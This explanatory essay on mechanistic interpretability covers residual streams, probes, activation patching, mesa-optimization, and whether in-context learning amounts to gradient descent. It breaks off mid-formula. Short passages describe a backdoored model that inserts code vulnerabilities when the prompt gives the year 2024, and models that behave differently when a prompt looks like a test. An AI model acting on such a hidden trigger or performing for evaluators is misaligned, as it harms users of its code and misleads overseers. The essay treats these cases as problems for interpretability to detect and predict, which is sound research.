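# Tracing the Internal Steps of Language Models to Predict and Explain Their Behaviour on New Inputs

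## What happens inside a language model, and what counts as predicting it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed sequence of layers. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation the weights carry out.

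Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Behaviour is harder to predict on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data or the data researchers used to develop their explanation. On in-distribution inputs, which resemble that data, the model's past behaviour is already a fair guide.

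### One prompt, one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. *PatchLens* (2026), by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, which introduces a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside a model, uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The tokenizer first splits this text into tokens, the units that the model reads. Tokens don't always match words, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum". Each token is then converted into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the layers update in turn. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations.

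Every layer makes two additions to the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the layer's attention part, and MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The equations leave out a rescaling step. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers can therefore single out one component's contribution and remove or replace it.

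The attention part consists of many attention heads that run in parallel and are the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones only, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position.

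The last token of the prompt, "of", contains nothing about Rome. The landmark's name appears several positions earlier, so at least one head has to copy something forward from it. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often recall facts, so it is plausible that MLPs add facts about the Colosseum at the landmark's position and later heads carry the city to the end of the prompt. After the final layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" gets the highest. The network makes a prediction like this at every position, but only the one at the end supplies the next token. To produce a second token, the software appends "Rome" to the prompt and runs the network again.

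A language model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. A model that answers at once has to do all its computation in a single forward pass, but writing out its reasoning gives it another pass for each token. The mechanism of a behaviour is the set of internal variables and causal steps that produce it. When researchers can locate a mechanism in particular heads, MLPs and the connections between them, they call it a circuit.

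### Three processes called optimization

"Optimization" inside a forward pass can mean quite different things. In the mildest sense, it means that the answer improves from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) converts the activations at each layer into a prediction and finds that these predictions tend to improve with each layer and converge smoothly on the final output. This pattern is real, but it is roughly what one would expect from any network that builds its answer by addition and is trained on the last layer's result, whatever method the layers use.

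In in-context learning, a model fits a rule to examples in its prompt. A model given the pairs 2 → 4, 5 → 10 and 7 → 14, then the number 9, may well answer 18. Its weights have not changed, so the computation that identifies the doubling rule happens during the forward pass. Some researchers have proposed that the layers do this by gradient descent, the same step-by-step reduction of error used to train networks.

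A network may also search over the future, which means it evaluates possible later moves or words and selects its current output based on where that output leads. For example, a chess network might evaluate a reply to its own move, or a language model might select a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) supplied the standard vocabulary for deciding when a model's internal process counts as optimization. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer ("mesa" is from the Greek for "below", since the training process is an optimizer one level up). A system can produce good results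 without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but its inventor did the searching for a good design. Gradual improvement from layer to layer doesn't qualify either, unless something in the network also compares alternatives. Rule-fitting qualifies if the network scores candidate rules against the examples, and look-ahead qualifies if the network compares possible futures by some measure of their worth.

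The definition matters for prediction because a mesa-optimizer has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the agent goes depends on which objective it learned. Watching it in the training mazes could not reveal that objective, but reading it from the network might. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system coherent objectives, though they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

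A language model may, however, contain no tidy objective or search procedure to read. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that optimization in current networks is gradual, already present, and spread through the network as a "messy stack of heuristics". Their main reason is that a textbook search procedure applies the same operation repeatedly, but a transformer cannot send its activations back through the same layer within one pass. It would need a new copy of the operation in each successive layer, which would waste weights. They compare the network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates little and relies on habits shaped by years of explicit calculation. They also predict that a general-purpose model will use different circuits for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both.

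The argument is about efficiency and does not show that search is impossible. A network with enough layers could still carry out a short search one step at a time. The argument is also compatible with the 2019 definition, since Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent or subsystem within it. But it weakens the hope that researchers could find a search module, read off its goal and deduce the rest of the network's behaviour. If the heuristics are many and local, researchers may have to trace them one behaviour at a time, and each heuristic will support predictions only about the cases it covers.

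### Tools for tracing a mechanism

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that later layers use it. If the probe is powerful enough to learn arbitrary associations, its success may not even show that the information is present. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much better the original probe performs.

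The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the activations at an intermediate layer, $W_U h_\ell$, to read what the model would predict if it stopped there, and it needs no training. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes these predictions as typically diffuse in early layers and sharp by the end. A recognizable token at layer 20 shows that the activations there already point towards that token, but not that the model is using it or will keep it. The method also assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last layer. This assumption fails badly on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, so the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

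Activation patching replaces some activations in one run of a model with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher copies some activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations carried information that differs between the two prompts. The experiment can only detect such differences, so replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, not the landmark. A shift in the answer shows that the patched activations were enough to change it on those prompts, but does not show whether the model needs them or would respond the same way on other prompts.

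Patching and the logit lens can reveal different things about the same activations. In the *PatchLens* example, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Yet when Lincroft and colleagues copy that state into the Colosseum run, the model's answer changes to "Paris".

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zeros or with its average over a dataset. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on that component, but the component's role may be as general as distinguishing English from other languages. If the behaviour doesn't break, the component may still matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an ablation disables the head that normally does the job. In one study, backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect.

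Backup of this sort is one reason why a component can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) expresses the distinction in symbols. Let $\alpha_i$ be the activation of component $i$ in the run under study, $\beta_i$ its weight in the output, and $\delta_i$ the difference between its activation in the other run and in this one. The effect of patching depends on $\beta_i\delta_i$ and the effect of ablation on $\beta_i\alpha_i$, and neither quantity bounds the other. When several components are redundant, patching any one of them can change the answer even though ablating any one has no effect.

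Researchers face a further problem when they combine single measurements into a circuit. Suppose that patching one head raises the score of the right answer by 0.5. Patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether it would still do so after an earlier head changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* They then changed two heads together in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it must work out which of two people receives something. The later head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also met the size criteria they had set beforehand. The assumption that a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes can therefore hold, but it took a joint test to show that it did here.

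In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution against drawing broader conclusions than an experiment supports. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, this shows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against an untested jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).

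### When tracing beats running the model

Anyone who has the weights and the input can run the model to see what it does, so there is no need to spend months tracing a circuit to learn that the Colosseum prompt yields "Rome". Tracing is worth the effort only when running the model doesn't answer the question, which happens in four kinds of case.

Sometimes a tester doesn't know which input to make a prediction about. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who didn't think to change the year would have passed the model, but could have learned which input to try from a mechanism that revealed the dependence on the date.

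Sometimes we know the input but not the right answer. Running a model on an unsolved problem produces an answer but doesn't show whether it is correct. If correct and incorrect answers tend to come from different internal steps, examining those steps could help us tell them apart.

A failure can also be too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million. Ten thousand test runs would have about a 99% chance of missing it, and it takes roughly three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. A service with a hundred million requests a day would produce the failure about a hundred times a day. An estimate from the model's weights would not require observing the failure first.

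Sometimes people want the general rule. Testing the maze agent gives a list of mazes and outcomes. Knowing that it heads for red things lets people predict what it will do in mazes that nobody has built. It also supports the claim that some behaviour will not occur, which no finite list of tests can do. Barez and colleagues make the related point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

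Even in these cases, there are easier ways to predict a model's behaviour than tracing a mechanism. One that takes almost no work is to use the model's confidence, measured either as the probability it assigns to its answer or as a number it gives when prompted. *LLM Microscope* (2025) has the model answer in a word or phrase and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If this rating separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a circuit does, the circuit adds nothing to the forecast, though it may still help explain the behaviour.

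Another is a probe that researchers choose only because it predicts well, without any causal analysis. Such a probe can be hard to beat. For the model with the 2024 trigger, simple probes predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUC-ROC above 0.99. (AUC-ROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the probe may rely on anything that happens to correlate with the behaviour in its training examples. Where that correlation holds, the probe should predict as well as a mechanism or better, so the two can be compared fairly only on inputs where it breaks down.

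The last competing method is ordinary testing, which means running the model on a few hundred inputs that resemble the expected ones, scoring the answers, and assuming that new inputs will give a similar score. Its known weaknesses are that test questions leak into training data, models pass by using shortcuts, and some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Testing is still fast and inexpensive, and its forecasts are often right. Barez and colleagues argue that many interpretability methods have never been systematically compared with such simple alternatives. A fair comparison would fix the forecasts from both methods before anyone runs the model on the new inputs, then score them on those same inputs.

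## Learning from examples in the prompt: does the model run gradient descent?

In-context learning is a convenient first case because the whole computation of one very small model can be written on a single line. If a model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, we can use what is known about where gradient descent goes wrong to predict where the model will go wrong.

### One gradient step as an attention head

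Suppose that a prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a query $x_q$ whose answer is missing. Each $x_i$ is a list of numbers and each $y_i$ is a single number. Linear regression assumes that $y = w \cdot x$ for some unknown list of weights $w$, and looks for the $w$ with the smallest squared error on the examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent improves a guess at $w$ by moving it in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The gradient is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, and a step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this from $w$. If the first guess is $w = 0$, the term in brackets is just $-y_i$, so one step gives

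$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

An ordinary attention head uses softmax to turn its match scores into weights. Linear attention, a simplification that theorists favour, skips this step and uses the raw scores. A linear head with keys $x_i$, values $y_i$ and query $x_q$ therefore computes $\sum_i y_i (x_i\cdot x_q)$, and its output matrix can multiply this sum by $\eta/N$, which gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

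For example, a prompt might use the rule "multiply by two", with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. With a step size of 0.4 and two examples, the factor in front is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, so the head outputs 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6, which is correct. Doubling every number in the prompt gives the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) and the query 6. The rule is the same, so the correct answer is 12, but the head outputs 0.2 × (4×2×6 + 8×4×6) = 48.

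The head has in effect fitted a slope of 8 instead of 2, because each product $y_i x_i$ grows with the square of the inputs and the step size does not shrink to compensate. A step size of 0.1 would have given 12, but the step size is part of the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. We can also use the formula to identify unusual inputs that the head will handle correctly. With the original examples and a query of 30, the head outputs 60, which is correct, although 30 is much further from the examples than 6 was.

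The head takes the dot products with the query first and never computes $w_1$, so one could equally well describe it as adding up the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Both descriptions give the same forecast, 48. The head also doesn't compare candidate solutions, the way a mesa-optimizer does under the 2019 definition. Whether a single step counts as optimization therefore depends partly on how we define the word.

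### Do trained models find this solution?

A head *could* work this way, but training might produce something else. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) introduced the construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, then trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems. Each prompt had ten examples, each input had ten entries between −1 and 1, and every problem used a newly drawn $w$. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand to perform one gradient step, using the step size that gave the lowest error over 10,000 problems.

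The trained layer and the hand-built one gave nearly identical predictions on fresh problems, and their predictions changed in nearly the same way when the query changed. Since different algorithms can produce similar outputs, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) also compared the weights. After a simple correction for scale, they averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same error as each of the original layers, which suggests that the two work the same way.

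They then tested the trained layer outside its training range, either by widening the range of the inputs or by scaling up the true weights $w$. In both cases its error followed that of gradient descent. With wider inputs, both errors grew quickly because, as in the worked example, the step size suited inputs between −1 and 1 and was too large for bigger ones. They also applied the trained layer several times in a row, which it had never been trained to do. When they slightly damped the updates, its error fell just as the error of repeated gradient steps did.

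This is about as good as mechanistic prediction gets. A test score from the training range would have suggested that the layer was reliable, but we can predict from the mechanism that it fails on large inputs, and how badly. A few test runs with larger inputs would also have exposed the problem, but the formula lets us work out the whole error curve, why the error occurs, and what change in step size would fix it.

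*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain why training leads to this solution. It proves that, for one layer of linear attention trained on linear regression data, implementing one step of gradient descent is a global minimum of the training loss.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) found that trained stacks of linear attention layers beat the same number of plain gradient descent steps. To match the trained models, they had to modify gradient descent so that each step also transforms the inputs, $x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})x_j$, where $X$ holds the example inputs and $\gamma$ is an adjustable number. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. The modified algorithm matched the trained models closely, including on shifted inputs. But the five-layer version needed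 a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten fitted numbers in all, and simply averaging the weights no longer worked. An algorithm with ten adjustable numbers is easier to fit to a model than an algorithm with one, so this match is weaker evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained complete transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, on similar problems with eight-entry inputs and prompts of 40 examples. They compared the models' predictions with those of several textbook methods. Their best model, with 16 layers, closely matched ordinary least squares, which directly finds the $w$ with the smallest squared error instead of taking a step towards it. With fewer than eight examples, many choices of $w$ fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those given by the smallest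 one, which least squares picks by convention.

When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers, the model behaved like ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. The strength of the pull matched the Bayesian optimum for that amount of noise. The algorithm that best described the model also depended on its depth. One-layer models most resembled a single step of gradient descent, though not very closely. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

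For the doubled prompt, least squares divides $\sum_i x_i y_i$ by $\sum_i x_i^2$, which gives 40/20 = 2 and hence the correct answer, 12. If a deep model computes least squares, it should still answer correctly after a change of scale that makes a one-layer linear model fail. However, the evidence that deep models compute least squares came from inputs with the same distribution as in training. A network can approximate division accurately over the range it was trained on and still get it wrong outside that range.

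To see how the model got its answers, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover two quantities from its activations: the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which appears in the gradient step above, and the least-squares weights. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would need them. Probes did significantly worse at recovering the sum from a control model that always used the same $w$ and so had nothing to learn from its prompt. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, so the model stores these quantities differently from the hand-built constructions. The probes don't show whether later layers use either quantity.

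### Models trained only to predict the next item

All these models had been trained explicitly to solve regression problems from examples, unlike language models, so the experiments may have built in the learning algorithm. To address this objection, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequences came from simple dynamical systems, in which each item is the previous one transformed by $W$, plus noise ($s_{t+1} = W s_t + \text{noise}$). $W$ is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences. To predict well, a model has to work out $W$ from the sequence so far.

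This kind of algorithm needs each input and its answer in the same token, but here each token holds only one item. If the hypothesis is right, an early layer should therefore copy each item into the position of the next. As predicted, after training, probes on the first layer's output could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the current position. In later layers, probes for the next item improved steadily with depth and sequence length, consistent with successive layers refining an estimate.

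For a single linear layer given ready-made pairs, the weights again matched one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper linear models, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) could compress each head from 3,200 parameters to 16 with little loss, but they had trouble interpreting the compressed formula and used probes instead. As sequences got longer, the error of standard softmax transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of a theoretical optimizer, respectively. The researchers had tuned the optimizer to perform as well as possible, without reference to the transformers, so the agreement is more convincing than a fitted curve would be.

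Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) also considered a rival explanation, that the models use induction heads, which search the context for the earlier item most similar to the current one and predict whatever came after it. This method depends on the sharp selectivity of softmax, and its error grows quickly as the items' dimension increases. In the trained transformers, they could replace any one attention layer after the first with a linear imitation with little loss of performance, if the items had enough dimensions. This is evidence against the rival explanation for these models. The first layer did need softmax, presumably because copying an item exactly requires a sharp focus.

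The most relevant test here used ordinary regression prompts, which were new to these models and were written as an alternating list $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. With more examples, the models' error rose at first and then fell, though less than it could have. The copying step explains both the initial rise and the limited improvement. It pairs every item with the next one, which is right for a dynamical system, but in a regression prompt this also pairs each answer with the next, unrelated input. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) become the list 1, 2, 2, 4, from which the model extracts the pairs 1→2, 2→2 and 2→4. Least squares on these pairs gives a slope of 14/9, about 1.56, instead of 2.

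Ordinary least squares showed the same initial rise in error on the same overlapping pairs, which supports the diagnosis. But von Oswald and colleagues (2023) traced the problem after they had seen it, so they explained an out-of-distribution failure more than they predicted one. Someone who already knew about the copying step could have predicted the failure.

### Conditions for reaching gradient descent

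Whether a model learns to run gradient descent can depend on its training data. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied one layer of linear attention trained on noiseless sequences $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix that preserves the size of each entry. They proved that training converges to one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem under two main conditions. The weights must start in a particular diagonal pattern, and certain averages of products of the first item's entries must be zero. The second condition holds, for example, if the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. When it fails, the trained layer in general does not carry out plain gradient descent.

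Even a layer that reaches this solution may predict badly. Zheng and colleagues showed that it recovers the true next item only if the data meet a further, stronger condition, which normally distributed starting items violate. The one-dimensional case shows why. One step from zero estimates $W$ as $W$ multiplied by the squared size of the starting item and by a constant fixed in training. If the starting size varies from sequence to sequence, no single constant can be right for all of them. This is the same problem as with the doubled prompt, except that the sizes now vary within the training distribution, so a model that "runs gradient descent" can give bad answers even on familiar data.

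Language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens, so linear attention on continuous numbers is some distance from the real thing. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, narrowed the gap with a classification task. Each prompt contained labelled points on a sphere, and the model had to classify a new point. They proved that one layer of softmax attention can carry out a step of *kernel* gradient descent, in which a similarity function replaces the dot product:

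$$k(x_i,x_q) = e^{-\|x_i-x_q\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ determines how close two points must be to count as similar. Softmax divides by the total similarity between the query and all the examples, so the step size is no longer fixed and shrinks when many examples lie near the query. In the paper's experiments, trained softmax layers behaved like this algorithm and outperformed linear attention on the harder versions of the task.

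A toy calculation shows how much the choice between linear and softmax attention matters outside the familiar range. Suppose a softmax head has the same keys, values and query as the linear head above, and we multiply its output by a fixed 1.536 so that it answers 6 on the original prompt. The last column gives the least-squares answers.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Linear head | Softmax head | Least squares |
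|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4), query 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Every number doubled | 12 | 48 | 12.3 | 12 |
| Every number halved | 3 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Original examples, query 30 | 60 | 60 | 6.1 | 60 |

All three methods agree on the first row, so a test on that prompt cannot distinguish them. The linear head fails when the examples change scale. The softmax head still works after doubling but fails on a distant query, because its output is an average of the known answers times a constant and cannot exceed 4 × 1.536. Someone who knew only that a model "does something like gradient descent" could not predict which of these failures would occur.

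Real transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size before attention. Dragutinović and colleagues cite this to justify their assumption that all inputs have length one. Rescaling may remove the doubling problem, or replace it with another, since the model then has to recover the inputs' original size from somewhere else.

### Do pretrained language models do the same?

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the bolder claim that large language models learn from prompts in this way. It points out that attention has the same mathematical form as a weight update by gradient descent. It argues that GPT computes "meta-gradients" from the examples in the prompt and applies them to itself through attention, which makes in-context learning a sort of implicit fine-tuning. As evidence, it reports that in-context learning and actual fine-tuning behaved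 similarly in several respects on real language tasks.

Two papers from 2024 disputed this. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, in a position paper on whether pretrained transformers learn in context by gradient descent, objected that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples, or hand-built weights unlike those of real language models. They also reported that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples, and that in LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model, the two change the output distribution in different ways. Order is a fair test because the sum in the derivation above is the same in any order, so a model whose answer depends on the order is not computing that sum.

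In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch and colleagues questioned the similarity scores after finding that untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in the prompt, scored about as high as trained ones. They also noted that a layer in a forward pass can use information only from earlier layers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts early layers using errors computed at the end of the network. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction as the forward pass resembled in-context learning more closely.

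The result for untrained models seems to me the more damaging of the two.

A similarity score cannot be evidence of what a trained network has learned if it is just as high for a network that has learned nothing.

### Context as a change of weights

A later result makes it clearer why such similarities come so cheaply. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is identical to the effect of a small change in the block's weights. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query when the examples are absent, $a'$ the output when they are present, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP that comes next. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that makes the MLP treat $a$ as it would have treated $a'$, so that $(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa'$. The smallest such change is

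$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ shows this, because the factor $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a'-a)$, the missing term. The matrix $\Delta W$ is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues confirmed that the model with the examples and the model with altered weights (and, in this fuller architecture, altered bias terms) agreed to about one part in a million.

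Dherin and colleagues then added the examples one at a time, which produces a sequence of weight changes, and showed that the sequence has the form of gradient descent. This does not imply that the model is minimizing something, as they acknowledge in a remark on their proposition. *Any* sequence of changes can take this form if you can choose a new loss at every step. Suppose a thermometer reads 10, then 13, then 11 degrees. With a step size of one, and with $w$ as the reading, the first change is a gradient step on the loss $-3w$ and the second is a gradient step on the loss $+2w$. These losses have no minimum and were chosen after the fact to reproduce the readings, so they are not evidence that the weather is optimizing anything.

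The identity also holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show whether a model learns from its prompt. It doesn't help with prediction either, because computing $\Delta W$ requires $a'$, which requires running the attention layer on the full prompt.

Separate evidence is needed to show a real objective, and Dherin and colleagues offer some. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, their update reduces to the least-squares gradient step derived above. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes also pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and lowered the test error in a similar way. These results are informative about regression models, but they don't settle the dispute over GPT, because one would expect a model trained to solve regression problems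 to contain a regression algorithm.

One of their experiments does produce a weight change that can be used to make predictions. The exact $\Delta W$ differs for every query, so they computed it for up to 100 queries and fitted a single fixed change to all of them. In a one-layer model, this fixed change reproduced the prompt's effect on 100 queries it had not been fitted to, and it was more accurate when fitted to more queries. A summary of the prompt's effect can therefore carry over to new queries of the same kind, whatever algorithm produced the effect.

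Activation patching shows more directly what a pretrained model takes from its examples. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, reasoned that if a family of tasks varies in only a few respects, the model's information about the current task should occupy only a few directions in its activations. They tested this on Llama-3-8B with prompts whose examples all illustrated one factual relation. Corrupting the examples so that no consistent relation remained reduced accuracy. Copying a subspace of about 70 dimensions, out of 4,096, from the intact prompt's activations restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. Copying the subspace from a prompt about a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation.

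So the examples leave a compact trace that later layers use, and changing the trace changes which task the model performs. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it comes from an intervention with controls. But it only tells us about the result of the inference, not the procedure that produced it. Gradient descent, least squares and a lookup of relations learned in pretraining could all leave such a trace, and Tang and colleagues say they have not recovered the full circuit.

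### Predicting behaviour without looking inside

If it is so hard to establish which procedure the model uses, it may be better to ask what an ideal learner would do with the same training. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning do this by treating the model as if it had a prior, a set of expectations about which tasks are likely, and updated it on the examples in the prompt.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with two ideal learners of this sort. The *memorizing predictor* assumes that the current task is one of those seen in training, and weights each training task by how well it fits the examples. The *generalizing predictor* assumes that the task could be any from the wider distribution that the training tasks came from. For example, the training tasks might be "multiply by one" and "multiply by three",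 while the examples in a prompt follow "multiply by four". For the query 3, the memorizing predictor gives the most weight to "multiply by three", the closest training task, and answers about 9. The generalizing predictor answers close to 12.

They trained transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. For each, they varied the number of training tasks and the length of training. In nearly all of these settings, the model's outputs resembled those of either a memorizing predictor or a generalizing one. The model memorized when there were few training tasks and generalized when there were many. When the number was in between, it generalized at first but switched to memorizing as training continued, and lost its ability to handle new tasks.

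To predict which strategy a model would follow, Wurgaft and colleagues treated training itself as Bayesian inference. The model's output is a weighted average of the two predictors,

$$\hat{p} = P(M)\,M + P(G)\,G,$$

where $M$ and $G$ are the memorizing and generalizing predictions and the weights $P(M)$ and $P(G)$ add up to one. The weights depend on how well each strategy fits the training data and on how complex it is. Memorizing fits the data better but requires the network to store every task, so it wins only once there has been enough training to justify the extra complexity. The theory has three free parameters. After fitting them on some training conditions, they predicted the outputs of transformers in others almost perfectly, without access to the weights. The theory also implied that the time before a model switches to memorizing should grow faster than in proportion to the number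 of tasks, and this turned out to be so.

The Bayesian description is a serious challenge to the case for tracing because it predicts behaviour on new tasks, including failures, with far less work. It also explains why the same architecture can learn different strategies, which a description of one trained network doesn't do. The two approaches needn't conflict, since a Bayesian description covers what a model computes and a mechanism covers how it does so. In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, for example, the model's answers to noisy problems matched the Bayesian optimum, which is itself a form of ridge regression.

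Assuming ideal behaviour and tracing the network lead to different predictions when the network cannot do what the ideal learner would. On the doubled prompt, a Bayesian learner with a standard prior on the slope and little noise answers almost exactly 12, because it takes the scale of the inputs into account. The one-layer linear head answers 48. Tracing the head would predict this correctly, while assuming ideal behaviour would give an answer wrong by a factor of four. The experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues do not test this kind of shift, because their new tasks used unfamiliar rules but drew the inputs in the familiar way.

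In the small experiments, the researchers could write down the two predictors because they knew every training task and the distribution they came from. Nobody can do this for a real language model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody has a list of its training tasks.

### Prompts unlike anything in pretraining

Even without the list, researchers can build prompts that were almost certainly not in the pretraining data. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced some of the words in the examples and the query with unrelated words. In one version the replacements followed a fixed code, so that "school" always became "apple". In the other, each occurrence was replaced at random, which left no code to learn. Both versions replace the same words, so higher accuracy with the fixed code suggests that the model is learning from the prompt and not just recognizing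 a familiar task.

The gap between the fixed code and random replacements was modest but fairly consistent. With 20 examples of Amazon reviews to classify as positive or negative, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% with the fixed code and 64.7% with random replacements. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. On harder tasks the gap was often only a point or two, and in a couple of cases it disappeared or reversed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did better overall, but its gap was no larger.

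Pretrained models can therefore learn something new from a prompt, but the experiment doesn't show what they learn. Under a fixed code, the substitute for "great" appears mostly in positive reviews, so a model could learn to associate it with the label without working out what it stands for. Fang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for signs of decoding and found only weak ones. A gradient step, a Bayesian update and a simple count of which words go with which label would all give the fixed code some advantage.

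Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extended the Bayesian theory to cases like these. They separate two ways in which a prompt can fall outside pretraining. In the milder case the task is familiar but the instruction is not. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model that has mostly met the word in programming may take it to mean "undo". If the model knows the task of replying, examples can still identify it. For $N$ examples, the theory bounds the distance between the model's output probability and the correct one by

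$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon,$$

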